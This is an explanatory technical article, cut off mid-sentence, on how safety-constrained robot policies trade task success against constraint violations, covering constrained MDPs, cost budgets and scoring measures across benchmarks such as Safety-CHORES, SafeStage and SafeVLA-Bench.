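# Trade-off between task success and constraint violation in safety-constrained robot policies

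## How a robot policy is trained under a safety constraint

A robot policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes what a robot senses at each moment and returns its next action. Engineers can train a policy to complete a task, such as fetching a mug, while keeping some measured harm, such as collisions, under a preset limit. These two aims often conflict. A robot that goes straight to the mug may knock a vase off the table, but if it moves slowly around every chair to avoid collisions, it may run out of time. The trade-off between task success and constraint violation is the amount of success a policy gives up for each reduction in harm.

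Control engineers have long designed machines to respect limits on position, speed and force, normally starting from an explicit model of the machine. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error against a numerical score, generally does not use such a model. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reviewed both traditions and noted that the number of publications on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens to over a thousand in a few years. Most of that work concerned small control problems. Since 2025 researchers have applied the same mathematics to much larger models that follow spoken or written instructions.

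Vision-language-action (VLA) policies map camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$, the probability of choosing action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the robot's observations so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $l$. Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. A visual encoder turns the images into vectors, a language model combines those with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the motor command. Most VLA policies learn first by imitation, where training raises the probability of the actions an expert took in recorded demonstrations. This objective has no safety term, so the policy learns only as much caution as the demonstrations contain.

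An episode is one attempt at a task, which ends when the robot finishes, stops or runs out of steps. At each step, the training program records a reward $r_t$, which measures progress on the task, and a cost $c_t$, which measures harm. The cost is typically 0 for a harmless step and 1 for a step with a violation. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, and its cumulative cost is the sum of its costs.

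### The Safety-CHORES benchmark

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Safety-CHORES, a benchmark that makes a convenient running example. It puts a simulated household robot into AI2-THOR, a photo-realistic simulator of indoor scenes, with houses from a computer-generated set of 150,000 and objects from a library of 800,000 three-dimensional models. In the Safety-ObjNav task, the robot must find its way through several rooms to a named object. In Safety-PickUp, it starts in front of a surface and must pick up a particular object there. In Safety-Fetch, it must find an object and then pick it up.

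The robot has two colour cameras, one facing the direction of travel and the other facing the arm. It chooses among 20 discrete actions. It can drive 20 cm, turn by 6 or 30 degrees, shift its arm by 2 or 10 cm, rotate its gripper by 10 degrees, pick something up, lower it, or declare a subtask or the whole episode finished. An episode fails if it passes 600 steps. The test set has about 200 tasks of each kind, in houses that were not used in training.

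In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) taught a policy to navigate and pick things up by imitating experts that follow shortest paths through simulated houses. Zhang and colleagues trained that policy further with reinforcement learning, for 15 million steps on each of the two simpler tasks and 25 million on Safety-Fetch.

Five kinds of unsafe event add to the cost:

| Event | What triggers it | Where the cost of 1 falls |
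|---|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a confined spot, where the map shows few reachable points nearby relative to unreachable ones | Every violating step |
| Blind spot | A collision with an object that is out of view now but was in view recently | Last step of the violating stretch |
| Fragile collection | Contact that disturbs an item in a dense cluster of movable objects | Last step of the violating stretch |
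| Critical point | Disturbance of a precariously placed object, such as a knife on a table edge | Last step of the violating stretch |
| Dangerous equipment | Contact with anything on a list of hazardous items, such as a gas canister | Every violating step |

To test for a critical point, the simulator gives every object a small push, runs the physics for a number of frames, marks any object that moved more than a set distance as unstable, and puts everything back. If the robot's action has disturbed one of the marked objects, the event counts as a critical point.

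The cumulative cost of an episode is the sum over all steps and all five kinds:

$$CC(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} c_k(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of the episode, $L$ its length in steps, and $c_k(s_t,a_t)$ the cost of kind $k$ when the robot takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Zhang and colleagues print part of a log for the instruction "find a bed". In the first two entries, the robot drives forward into a door while a wall, a table and the door are in the camera's view. If the doorway is tight enough to count as a corner, these entries add a cost of 2. As an invented ending, suppose the robot then backs out, runs into a scooter it saw a moment ago but no longer sees (1), and jolts a kitchen counter so that an egg rolls off (1). If it then reaches the bed, the episode counts as a success with a cumulative cost of 4.

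Results based on this total cost reflect how long a robot persists in a mistake as well as how many separate mistakes it makes. A robot that keeps driving into the same door for 50 steps, for example, collects a cost of 50. Every violation also adds the same cost, whether the robot nudges a door or touches a lit stove. Zhang and colleagues chose equal weights because severity depends on context. Broken glassware in a laboratory, for instance, matters more than a dropped cup at home. But they regard severity weights as necessary for real deployment.

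The equal weights matter because some kinds of event are much more common than others. Before any safety training, the imitation-trained policy had an average cumulative cost of 13.28, of which corners accounted for 7.45, blind spots for 5.05, and the other three kinds together for 0.78. Collisions in corners and blind spots therefore made up about 94 percent of the cost, so a policy could halve its total without becoming any safer around knives.

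### The constrained problem

The standard way to state "do the task, but stay within this much harm" is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next situation depends on the present one and the action taken. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget $b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le b$$

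The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among all policies whose expected cumulative cost is at most $b$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes the average over episodes when the robot follows policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later steps. This formula applies the same factor to cost, so late accidents count for less, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also notes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the SafeVLA training settings, a collision at step 300 would carry about 5 percent of the weight of one at the start. Zhang and colleagues report cumulative cost without a discount, so the quantity in their results is closely related to the one in the formal constraint but not identical to it.

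The budget works as a threshold. A policy over budget is unacceptable however well it does the task, and a policy under budget gains nothing from being safer still. The SafeVLA definition allows a separate budget for each kind of event, but the training procedure adds the five costs together and holds the total to a single budget, so a policy can offset a fallen knife with one fewer bump into a door.

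### Dominance and the trade-off curve

Different budgets lead to different policies, and comparing them takes some care, because a policy with fewer violations may simply be doing less. Take three invented policies for the fetching task:

| Policy | Task success rate | Average cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 12 |
| B | 80% | 2 |
| C | 75% | 6 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C because it succeeds more often and has a lower average cost, so there is no reason to choose C if only these two measures matter. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, which here means A and B. Moving from A to B lowers success by 10 points and average cost by 10. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a collision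 does in the real world, which the curve does not show.

Choosing between policies at random makes more trade-offs possible. A robot that runs A on 40 percent of episodes and B on the rest has an average cost of 6, the same as C, but succeeds 84 percent of the time against C's 75. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for problems with several rewards and finitely many situations and actions, the achievable values within the safety limits form a convex set, with no gaps or dents, as long as policies may randomise. They also apply dominance only among policies that already satisfy the constraints, because the best policy within a budget may well be dominated by one that exceeds it. Removing the unsafe policies from an unconstrained frontier can therefore miss some of the best safe ones, which were never on it.

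### Three ways to include safety

The oldest method is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a weight $\lambda$ before training and replaces the reward $r_t$ with $r_t - \lambda c_t$, where $c_t$ is the safety cost. Zhang and colleagues use two baselines, one without a penalty and one with it. FLaRe fine-tunes the imitation-trained policy for task reward alone, while FLaRe-RS subtracts the safety costs from the reward before fine-tuning.

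The toy policies show a drawback of using a fixed penalty. If success earns a reward of 1, a policy's score is its success rate minus $\lambda$ times its average cost. Policy A scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 0.01, policy B scores highest when it is above 0.01, and C never does. A designer who would accept an average cost of 6 cannot reliably get it with any $\lambda$, because a tiny change in $\lambda$ moves the average cost from 12 to 2. Real training has many policies in between and the jumps are less stark, but this sensitivity is a standard complaint. *SafeDojo* (2026), a later method for training VLA policies, rejects the fixed penalty both for this reason and because a trajectory with enough reward can still score well while exceeding the intended cost.

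The second way is to fix the budget and let training find the weight. In this setting $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected cumulative cost. The multiplier rises while the measured cost exceeds $b$ and falls while it is below. With a budget of 6 in the toy case, $\lambda$ would ideally settle at 0.01, where A and B score equally, and the policy at the 40–60 mixture. At any given moment the policy is still training against a penalty. What has changed is the number the designer must supply. A budget is in units of harm per episode, which people can reason about, whereas a penalty weight is an exchange rate between reward and harm that they would have to guess. SafeVLA and SafeDojo both work this way.

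A safety filter is a separate layer that runs between the policy and the motors while the robot operates, and it does not change how the policy is trained. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes it as independent of the policy. It checks each proposed action, passes safe ones on, and modifies unsafe ones. At the doorway in the log, a filter with a correct map would predict that driving forward leads to contact and would substitute a stop or a turn.

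Deciding what counts as safe is difficult because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a robot is a metre from a wall and moving too fast to brake in time. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in motor racing, therefore uses the set of all states from which some way of acting can avoid a violation indefinitely, and its filter intervenes only when an action would take the vehicle out of that set. Computing such a set requires a model of how the vehicle or robot moves. *SafeDojo*, which proposes a competing approach, argues that filters of the common control-barrier type also need precise geometry and camera calibration, which it considers impractical for VLA robots in open-ended surroundings. A filter also leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the policy may keep proposing the same unsafe action.

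The survey *Physical AI* considers run-time protection necessary even after constrained training, because the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions.

### Why a limit on the average permits violations

The constraint in a CMDP applies to the expected cumulative cost, which can be the same for policies that behave very differently. Suppose the budget is 2 per episode. One policy lightly touches two objects in every episode, for a cost of 2 each time. Another has no cost in 98 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other two. Both average 2 and satisfy the constraint, although a household would probably not find them equally acceptable.

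A limit on average cost also limits how often high-cost episodes can occur. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives $P(CC \ge k) \le b/k$, where $CC$ is an episode's undiscounted cost and $b$ is the budget. With a budget of 2, at most one episode in five can reach a cost of 10, but every episode could still contain a violation. To guarantee with this inequality that no more than 5 percent of episodes contain a violation, the budget would have to be 0.05.

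Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels. At the strongest level, the constraint holds at every step; at the middle level, it holds with at least a stated probability; and at the weakest, the method only encourages compliance. They place penalties and limits on expected cost at the weakest level. Methods that certify or correct a controller's output typically reach one of the two stronger levels, provided their assumptions about the robot are correct. By this classification, a multiplier is a better-behaved way to choose a penalty, but it gives no stronger guarantee about any single episode.

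One intermediate option, which Zhang and colleagues name for future work, is conditional value at risk, the average over only the worst episodes. Over the worst 2 percent, this average is 2 for the policy that brushes against things and 100 for the one that usually has no violations, so a limit on it would distinguish two policies that a limit on the mean cannot.

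## How success and violations are scored

A CMDP budget limits average cumulative cost, but researchers also compare policies by how often the robot finishes the task, how often it violates a constraint, and how severe the violations are. The choice of measure can change which of two policies ranks higher, and even whether there appears to be a trade-off.

### Four outcomes of an episode

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated tasks that a robot arm can complete either safely or unsafely. In one, the robot must put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. The safe method is to take the bottle down first. If the arm moves the can straight away, the bottle falls, but a program that only checks whether the can is on the plate still records a success. The researchers ran each of four existing policies 30 times on every task, for a total of 11,640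 episodes per wording of the instructions.

Every task has one safety condition, so each episode has one of four outcomes. With the plain instruction, the shares were:

| | No violation | Violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 9.84% | 23.90% | 33.74% |
| Task not completed | 20.50% | 45.76% | 66.26% |
| Total | 30.34% | 69.66% | 100% |

The task success rate, 33.74 percent, is the top row's total, the sum of the safe success rate (9.84 percent) and the success-but-unsafe rate (23.90 percent). The violation rate, 69.66 percent, also includes failed episodes with a violation.

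Each of these figures is a share of all episodes. Luo and colleagues also report that 70.84 percent of successes were unsafe. This counts the same episodes as the 23.90 percent figure but divides by the number of successes. These two figures are enough to calculate the others. Dividing 23.90 by 0.7084 gives a task success rate of 33.74 percent, and subtracting the unsafe successes leaves 9.84 percent for safe successes.

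The labels come from an automatic checker that reads object positions and contacts from the simulator. The researchers compared its labels with human reviewers' judgments of 240 videos. The reviewers agreed with about 96 percent of its unsafe labels, and it flagged about 99 percent of the episodes they judged unsafe.

The success-but-unsafe rate can fall simply because a robot succeeds less often. When Luo and colleagues added a description of the hazard and the necessary precaution to the instruction, this rate fell from 23.90 to 16.11 percent. That drop does not show that the warning worked, because task success also fell to 22.02 percent, safe success fell to 5.91 percent, and the violation rate rose slightly to 71.56 percent.

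### Bounds on safe success

If a paper gives only the task success rate and the violation rate, the reader cannot calculate safe success exactly, but can put limits on it. Let $T$ be the task success rate, $S$ the share of episodes without a violation, and $q$ the safe success rate. Safe successes belong to both groups, so $q$ cannot exceed either $T$ or $S$. The share of episodes that are successful, violation-free or both is $T+S-q$, because adding $T$ and $S$ counts the safe successes twice. That share cannot exceed 1, so $q$ must be at least $T+S-1$. Together:

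$$\max(0,\;T+S-1)\;\le\;q\;\le\;\min(T,\,S)$$

For given $T$ and $S$, safe success is highest when as many violations as possible occur in failed episodes, and lowest when as many as possible occur in successful ones. The gap between these limits is the smallest of $T$, $1-T$, $S$ and $1-S$, so the bounds are tight for a policy that nearly always succeeds and loose when both rates are near 0.5.

In the SafeStage results, $T$ is 0.337 and $S$ is 0.303, so the safe success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 30.3 percent. The actual rate is 9.8 percent, close to the 10.2 percent expected if success and safety were independent.

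The looseness matters when comparing kinds of task. Some SafeStage tasks test whether the arm or its load hits something on the way, and others test whether the scene is stable after the robot lets go:

| Hazard | Task success | Violation rate | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the way | 34.8% | 67.9% | 17.1% |
| After release | 35.2% | 52.1% | 5.6% |

The policies had a lower violation rate after release, but they completed those tasks safely only a third as often, and most of their violation-free episodes on those tasks were failures. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can get a low violation rate by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. Their example is Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, which had the lowest violation rate after release (39 percent) but completed only 11 percent of tasks overall.

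### An audit of existing benchmarks

SafeStage consists of tasks designed to be hazardous. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds safety checks to two widely used simulated benchmarks, leaving their tasks and tests for success unchanged. Eighteen policies each ran 200 episodes in each of the four suites of LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks. Nine policies each ran 50 episodes of each of 18 kinds of task in RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks. In total, the audit covers 24 different policies and 22,500 episodes.

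An episode counts as unsafe if it breaks any applicable limit. Three of the eight limits set a ceiling of 200 newtons on contact forces. The others concern:

- moving an uninvolved object by 5 mm or more
- tilting a carried object by 15 degrees or more
- letting a held object slip by 2 cm
- reaching 87 newton-metres of torque at a joint
- the arm colliding with itself

A limit applies only where it makes sense for the task. For example, the tilt limit does not apply when the robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

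The fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90 percent broke a limit in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. In the kitchens, 38 to 56 percent of successful episodes were unsafe. The two ranges are not directly comparable because the tabletop range includes failed episodes. Among successful episodes only, an average of 19.6 percent were unsafe on the tabletop and 45.9 percent in the kitchens.

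For the best tabletop policies, the bounds nearly determine the safe success rate. VLA-Adapter, which had the fewest violations among them, succeeded in 97.6 percent of episodes and avoided violations in 82.0 percent, so its safe success rate had to be between 79.6 and 82.0 percent. The actual rate was 80.6 percent.

The kitchen results show how the choice of measure can create or remove a trade-off. Fan and colleagues ran these five policies from the same starting conditions, and the last column follows by subtraction:

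| Policy | Task success | No violation | Success but unsafe | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 24.6% | 29.0% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 30.4% | 33.7% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 31.1% | 37.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 44.2% |

The success-but-unsafe rate rises sharply with task success. However, the share of episodes without a violation hardly changes while task success nearly doubles, and safe success rises with each row down the table. Safe and unsafe successes grew together because between 45 and 48 percent of each policy's successes were unsafe. Training did not penalise these policies for taking an unsafe path to the goal, so the table does not show how much a safety constraint would reduce task success.

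Unsafe successes account for only part of the harm, because failed episodes can also break limits. In the 18,000 episodes that Fan and colleagues used for comparisons across benchmarks, 58 percent of failures broke a limit, compared with 22 percent of successes. Part of this difference probably comes from the kitchens, where both failures and violations were more common.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the limits chosen. With a force limit of 100 newtons, the average share of violation-free episodes falls from 78.1 to 60.9 percent on the tabletop and from 49.1 to 26.3 percent in the kitchens. With a limit of 500 newtons, it rises to 87.0 percent on the tabletop and 76.8 percent in the kitchens. Fan and colleagues found that the ranking of policies mostly survives moderate changes like these, but with the 500-newton limit, none of the five task suites kept the same sole leader on this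 measure.

Some violations may also be due more to the task than to the policy. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode broke a limit, regardless of the policy. The audit cannot establish whether that task has a safe solution, whereas Luo and colleagues kept only tasks that had a safe solution. Simulated contact forces are also approximate. In a small trial on a real arm, Fan and colleagues checked two of the eight kinds of limit from video and found violations in 4 of 26 successful episodes.

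### Duration and severity

A violation rate counts a light touch and a crash equally. One alternative is to count the steps a robot spends in contact or otherwise in violation, as Safety-CHORES does for collisions in corners. But a longer violation is not necessarily more severe. In the audit, the median unsafe episode spent only one consecutive step (50 ms) above the force limit on the tabletop and four (200 ms) in the kitchens. Objects the robot pushed aside stayed out of place for a median of more than 40 steps. If every violating step added 1 to the penalty, nudging a cup by 6 mm could be penalized 40 times as much as slamming the arm into a cabinet.

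Fan and colleagues therefore measure severity separately, by how far an episode went past a limit:

$$d=\min\left(1,\;\frac{\max(0,\;x-\tau)}{s-\tau}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the worst value in the episode, $\tau$ is the limit, and $s$ is a level that clearly counts as severe, usually twice the limit. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1. A self-collision always scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation, and the policy's severity index is the average over all episodes, counting safe ones as 0.

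This index can reverse a ranking based on frequency. In the kitchens, $\pi_0$, a VLA policy, had fewer unsafe successes than its successor $\pi_{0.5}$ (12.3 against 19.8 percent of episodes) but a higher severity index (0.318 against 0.195). The index does not account for how long a violation lasted or how many others there were. Violations of different limits can also get the same score without being equally harmful. For example, a cup tilted by 30 degrees and a 400-newton impact both score 1.

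### Two published scores for SafeVLA

Zhang and colleagues report that their constrained policy, SafeVLA, succeeds in 86.5 percent of navigation episodes with an average cumulative cost of 1.854. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) use SafeVLA as a baseline on the same benchmark and report a success rate of 59 percent with a cost of 1.82. The main stated difference is that Zhang and colleagues count every completed task as a success, while Tayal and Nambi count only episodes in which the robot reaches the goal without any violation.

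If both papers had scored the same policy, 27.5 percent of its episodes would be unsafe successes, or about a third of all successes. Another 13.5 percent of episodes are failures, so between 27.5 and 41 percent of episodes would contain a violation, depending on how many failures include one. For the average cost across all episodes to be 1.85, the episodes with violations would need to average between 4.5 and 6.7, which is plausible if the robot hits the same corner a few times in an episode.

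The policies were probably not identical, though. Tayal and Nambi describe training all methods from the same starting checkpoint, which used the SigLIP image encoder, whereas Zhang and colleagues started from a version of SPOC that used DINOv2. Both navigation tests used 200 tasks and a limit of 600 steps. With 200 tasks, sampling error is far too small to explain a gap of 27 points. The nearly equal costs suggest that the policies behaved similarly, which would make the definition the main cause of the gap.

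There is some reason to doubt this explanation. Tayal and Nambi's appendix defines success in another of their test environments as simply reaching the goal. Their unconstrained baseline on the fetching task also has a success rate of 15 percent and a cost of 14.1, almost the same as the 14 percent and 13.97 that Zhang and colleagues report for the imitation-trained policy under the looser definition. A policy with that much cost would normally have a lower success rate under the stricter definition. If the 59 percent also includes unsafe arrivals, the gap must come from the re-run. Reporting both measures for the same policy would resolve the question, but neither paper does so.

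Until then, the two sets of scores should not be compared with each other. Tayal and Nambi's own policy scores 68 percent on navigation, which is an improvement on 59 percent but would look like a large loss next to 86.5 percent.

### When the episode ends

Cumulative cost also depends on episode length, because the cost at each step is never negative. If a hypothetical robot has an independent 1 percent chance of a violation at every step, and each violation adds 1 to the cost, its expected cost is 6 over 600 steps and 1 over 100 steps. If the evaluator ends each episode at the first violation, the same robot's cost can only be 0 or 1, and its expected cost over episodes of up to 600 steps is $1-0.99^{600}$, or just under 1.

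Ending an episode at the first violation also changes the success rate. The robot cannot finish the task after a violation, so unsafe success is impossible and the task success rate equals the safe success rate. Tayal and Nambi use this rule in a test where a robot arm must reach a target beside a cylinder, and the episode ends if the arm touches the cylinder.

In their test with a small wheeled robot, the episode continues when the robot comes within 0.6 m of the obstacle, and each step inside that distance adds 1 to the cost. Training episodes last at most 100 steps and evaluation episodes at most 400, so a robot stuck beside the obstacle could accumulate four times the cost in evaluation. Even on Safety-CHORES, papers may use different rules for ending an episode. Tayal and Nambi list a "hard-failure event" as one way for an episode to end, while Zhang and colleagues describe only the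 step limit and the robot's decision to finish.

A robot can also keep its cost down by finishing quickly, by declaring the task over, or by standing still, as the SafeVLA policy often did when the task was impossible. Cumulative cost alone does not distinguish these cases. Dividing it by the number of steps corrects for length in the invented example, but it would give a misleadingly low cost to a robot that crashes once and then stands still for 500 steps. Reporting total cost together with episode length and success is therefore more informative.

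Ending a trial at the moment of success can also hide harm. An orange dropped onto a plate from too high may count as delivered before it rolls off. Luo and colleagues therefore hold the robot still after each success and let the simulation run for another five seconds. In their tasks with hazards after release, 84 percent of successes were unsafe.

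## How cost budgets are chosen

In a CMDP, someone has to choose the budget before training starts. There is no agreed limit on collisions per episode for household robots, so researchers copy a limit from an established benchmark, set the budget to a fraction of an unconstrained policy's cost, start from a physical limit, or constrain a predicted cost instead of a measured one. Some set several budgets at once or leave the choice to the robot's operator.

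### The benchmark limit of 25

In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a simple robot must, for example, reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. They gave every constrained algorithm the same limit, an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Later work on general-purpose algorithms adopted this limit, and papers were still using it in 2025.

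A shared cost limit makes algorithms easier to compare. If one team allowed a cost of 50 and another allowed 10, the first could report a higher reward without having a better method. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compare their training method with eight others under the same cost limit, using simulated robots with a speed limit.

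A limit like 25 is not tied to a particular harm. When researchers carry a limit over from an unrelated simulated task, it does not represent the "domain-specific safety requirements" that Hazra and colleagues say constraint limits represent. It can also be stricter or laxer than the researchers intended. If unconstrained policies have an average cost of 30 on one task and 200 on another, a limit of 25 requires a reduction of 17 percent on the first task and 88 percent on the second.

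### Converting a budget between units

A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps allows violations on 2.5 percent of steps. In the LIBERO tabletop tasks, where each step lasts 50 milliseconds, that would be 1.25 seconds of contact in every 50 seconds.

The formal CMDP constraint discounts later costs, which changes the number. If the expected cost is $\rho$ at every step, the discounted total over $L$ steps is

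$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\rho=\rho\,\frac{1-\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\rho=0.025$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $L=1000$, the discounted budget is 2.5. Entering the undiscounted budget of 25 in its place would allow $\rho=0.25$, a violation on one step in four.

The conversion also assumes that violations are spread evenly. The discounted total is 22.2 if all 25 occur in the first 25 steps, but about 0.001 if they all occur in the last 25. A discounted budget therefore barely restricts a robot that crashes only near the end of a long episode.

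*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022; not the SafeVLA team) uses the same conversion to relate a limit on the episode to a limit on each step. If the expected cost at every step is at most $(1-\gamma)d$, the expected discounted total is at most $d$. The reverse does not hold, because a robot can stay within $d$ and still incur all of that cost in one short stretch. The researchers consider a limit on the total suitable for quantities that add up, such as energy use, and a limit on each step essential for preventing accidents.

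### A fraction of the unconstrained policy's cost

In the first version of the SafeVLA paper, Zhang and colleagues start by requiring zero cost in every episode. They consider that problem infeasible to solve directly by reinforcement learning, so they instead limit the average cost to a budget, which is a hyperparameter. They set the budget to 20 percent of the cost that FLaRe, their reward-only baseline, reaches on the same task by the end of training.

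Yiming Zhang, Quan Vuong and Keith Ross had already used an unconstrained policy as a reference in 2020, when they limited simulated walking robots to half the speed it reached. Their limit was a speed, which has a physical meaning apart from the policy, unlike a limit set at a fifth of one policy's collisions.

The rule has practical advantages. It adjusts automatically to tasks with different lengths and different numbers of obstacles, and it always demands an improvement on the baseline. The following table applies it to the test costs in the SafeVLA paper:

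| Task | FLaRe's cost | 20% budget | SafeVLA's cost | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 12.356 | 2.47 | 1.854 | 75% |
| Safety-PickUp | 7.076 | 1.42 | 0.372 | 26% |
| Safety-Fetch | 43.364 | 8.67 | 8.084 | 93% |

A budget of this kind largely determines the reported cost reduction. Zhang and colleagues' headline result is an 83.58 percent reduction from the baseline in the total cost of the three tasks. A policy that exactly used up each budget would have reduced cost by 80 percent. The fetching task dominates the result because it accounts for 69 percent of the baseline's total cost.

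The rule gives the loosest budget to the baseline that incurs the most cost. A robot may incur six times as much cost when fetching an object as when picking one up, although a collision is no less harmful during a fetch. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since the robot has to cross several rooms, but some of it comes from avoidable cost that FLaRe incurs along the way.

The size of a cost reduction also depends on the reference policy. On the fetching task, SafeVLA's cost of 8.084 is 81 percent lower than FLaRe's but only 42 percent lower than the imitation-trained policy's cost of 13.97. The imitation-trained policy's cost is about a third of FLaRe's, but it succeeds in only 14 percent of episodes, compared with 60.5 percent for FLaRe. Tayal and Nambi found a similar cost, 8.98, when they re-ran SafeVLA on this task, but their unconstrained policy had a cost of 14.1, so they measured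 a reduction of only 36 percent.

### Whether 20 percent was chosen in advance

Zhang and colleagues also trained navigation policies with budgets of 10 and 50 percent of FLaRe's cost:

| Share of FLaRe's cost | Budget | Realised cost | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.18 | 5.909 | 86.8% |
| 20% | 2.47 | 1.854 | 86.5% |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.162 | 82.2% |

These budgets use a reference of 12.356, and all three policies stay within them. Another version of the paper gives the reference as 11.5982, which lowers the 20 percent budget to about 2.32. The 20 percent policy is still well within budget, but the other two slightly exceed theirs, with costs of 5.909 against a budget of 5.80 and 1.162 against 1.160. The finding that cost stays within the specified range therefore depends on which reference was used.

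The 20 percent row has exactly the same success rate and cost as the paper's main navigation result. The 20 percent figure may therefore have been fixed beforehand, with the other two runs added as a check, or it may have been picked as the best compromise after all three runs. Someone choosing from this table would probably pick 20 percent, because moving from 50 to 20 percent lowers cost by about 4 units and success by 0.3 points, while moving from 20 to 10 percent lowers cost by only 0.7 units and success by another 4.3 points.

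That pattern is only weak evidence that the researchers chose the budget after the sweep. Twenty percent is a natural round number to start from, and they describe the sweep as a test of how the budget affects performance. They also used 20 percent for the other two tasks, which the sweep does not cover.

With 200 test tasks, a success rate of 86.5 percent has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If three policies were equally good, reporting the one with the highest measured success would overstate its true rate by about 2 points on average, nearly half of SafeVLA's 4.3-point lead over FLaRe on navigation. Choosing the budget fraction on a separate set of validation houses before running the test would remove this possible bias.

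The sweep is also too small to identify the best fraction precisely. If the test runs are independent, the 4.3-point drop between the 20 and 10 percent budgets has a standard error of about 3.6 points. A second sweep could plausibly show no drop, which would make 10 percent the better choice.

### Physical and legal limits

A limit can also be based on what people, objects or machines can withstand. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets limits on contact force and pressure for different parts of the body. Unlike a fraction of a baseline's cost, such a limit does not change when a different policy is trained, and a safety inspector can use a force gauge to check that a robot stays within it.

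A force limit defines what counts as a violation but not how many violations are acceptable. If each step above the permitted force has a cost of 1 and the rule allows no such steps, the budget is zero, which creates difficulties in training. A positive budget means the designer accepts some violations on average. An energy limit is easier to convert into a budget because a battery's capacity already limits total energy use.

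A budget based only on a joint's torque rating can also miss unsafe behaviour, as the SafeVLA-Bench audit illustrates. Its torque limit of 87 newton-metres matches the rating of the larger joints on the Franka arm that many of these benchmarks simulate. Fan and colleagues found no successful episode, on the tabletop or in the kitchens, that was unsafe because of torque. Many of the violations came from contact forces and displaced objects instead. Training with a torque budget would not have prevented those unsafe successes, because the rating protects the robot's joints and a robot can knock over objects without exceeding it.

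Reaction time is another physical basis for a budget. In the 2022 evaluation described above, Zhang and colleagues require that the expected discounted cost from every situation the robot reaches stay below a limit $\delta$. They prove that if $\delta\le\epsilon\gamma^T$, the expected cost at any single step within the next $T$ steps is at most $\epsilon$. The designer can then choose $T$ based on how long the robot needs to avoid a hazard. Their example is a racing car that can slow down and steer around an obstacle 20 steps away. Looking further ahead does not change the car's best course of action, so a lower $\delta$ need not make it more cautious.

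They use $\delta=0.1$ for all six test tasks, which include a four-legged robot with a speed limit, a quadrotor that must stay inside a permitted area, an arm pushing a cube past an obstacle, and a car in traffic. They calculate that this covers at least 100 steps of look-ahead when every violation costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision certain to happen in 229 steps has a discounted cost of 0.1.

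The calculation is less reassuring when a collision is possible but not certain. A 10 percent chance of a collision at the present step also has an expected discounted cost of 0.1, as does a 27 percent chance of a collision 100 steps ahead. By the same formula, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.037 to keep the chance of a collision below 10 percent at each of the next 100 steps.

If violations occur at a constant rate, a discounted total of 0.1 allows them in one step per thousand, which is 25 times stricter than the Safety Gym limit. SafeVLA's 20 percent navigation budget falls between the two limits, at about four steps per thousand if an episode lasts the full 600 steps.

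### A budget on predicted contact

Counting collisions during training requires either a simulator that reports them or a real robot that collides with obstacles. *SafeDojo* needs neither while training the policy, because the policy learns inside a video world model, a network that predicts future camera frames from the robot's proposed actions. A second network, the safety head, estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each predicted step.

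The cost of a predicted trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities:

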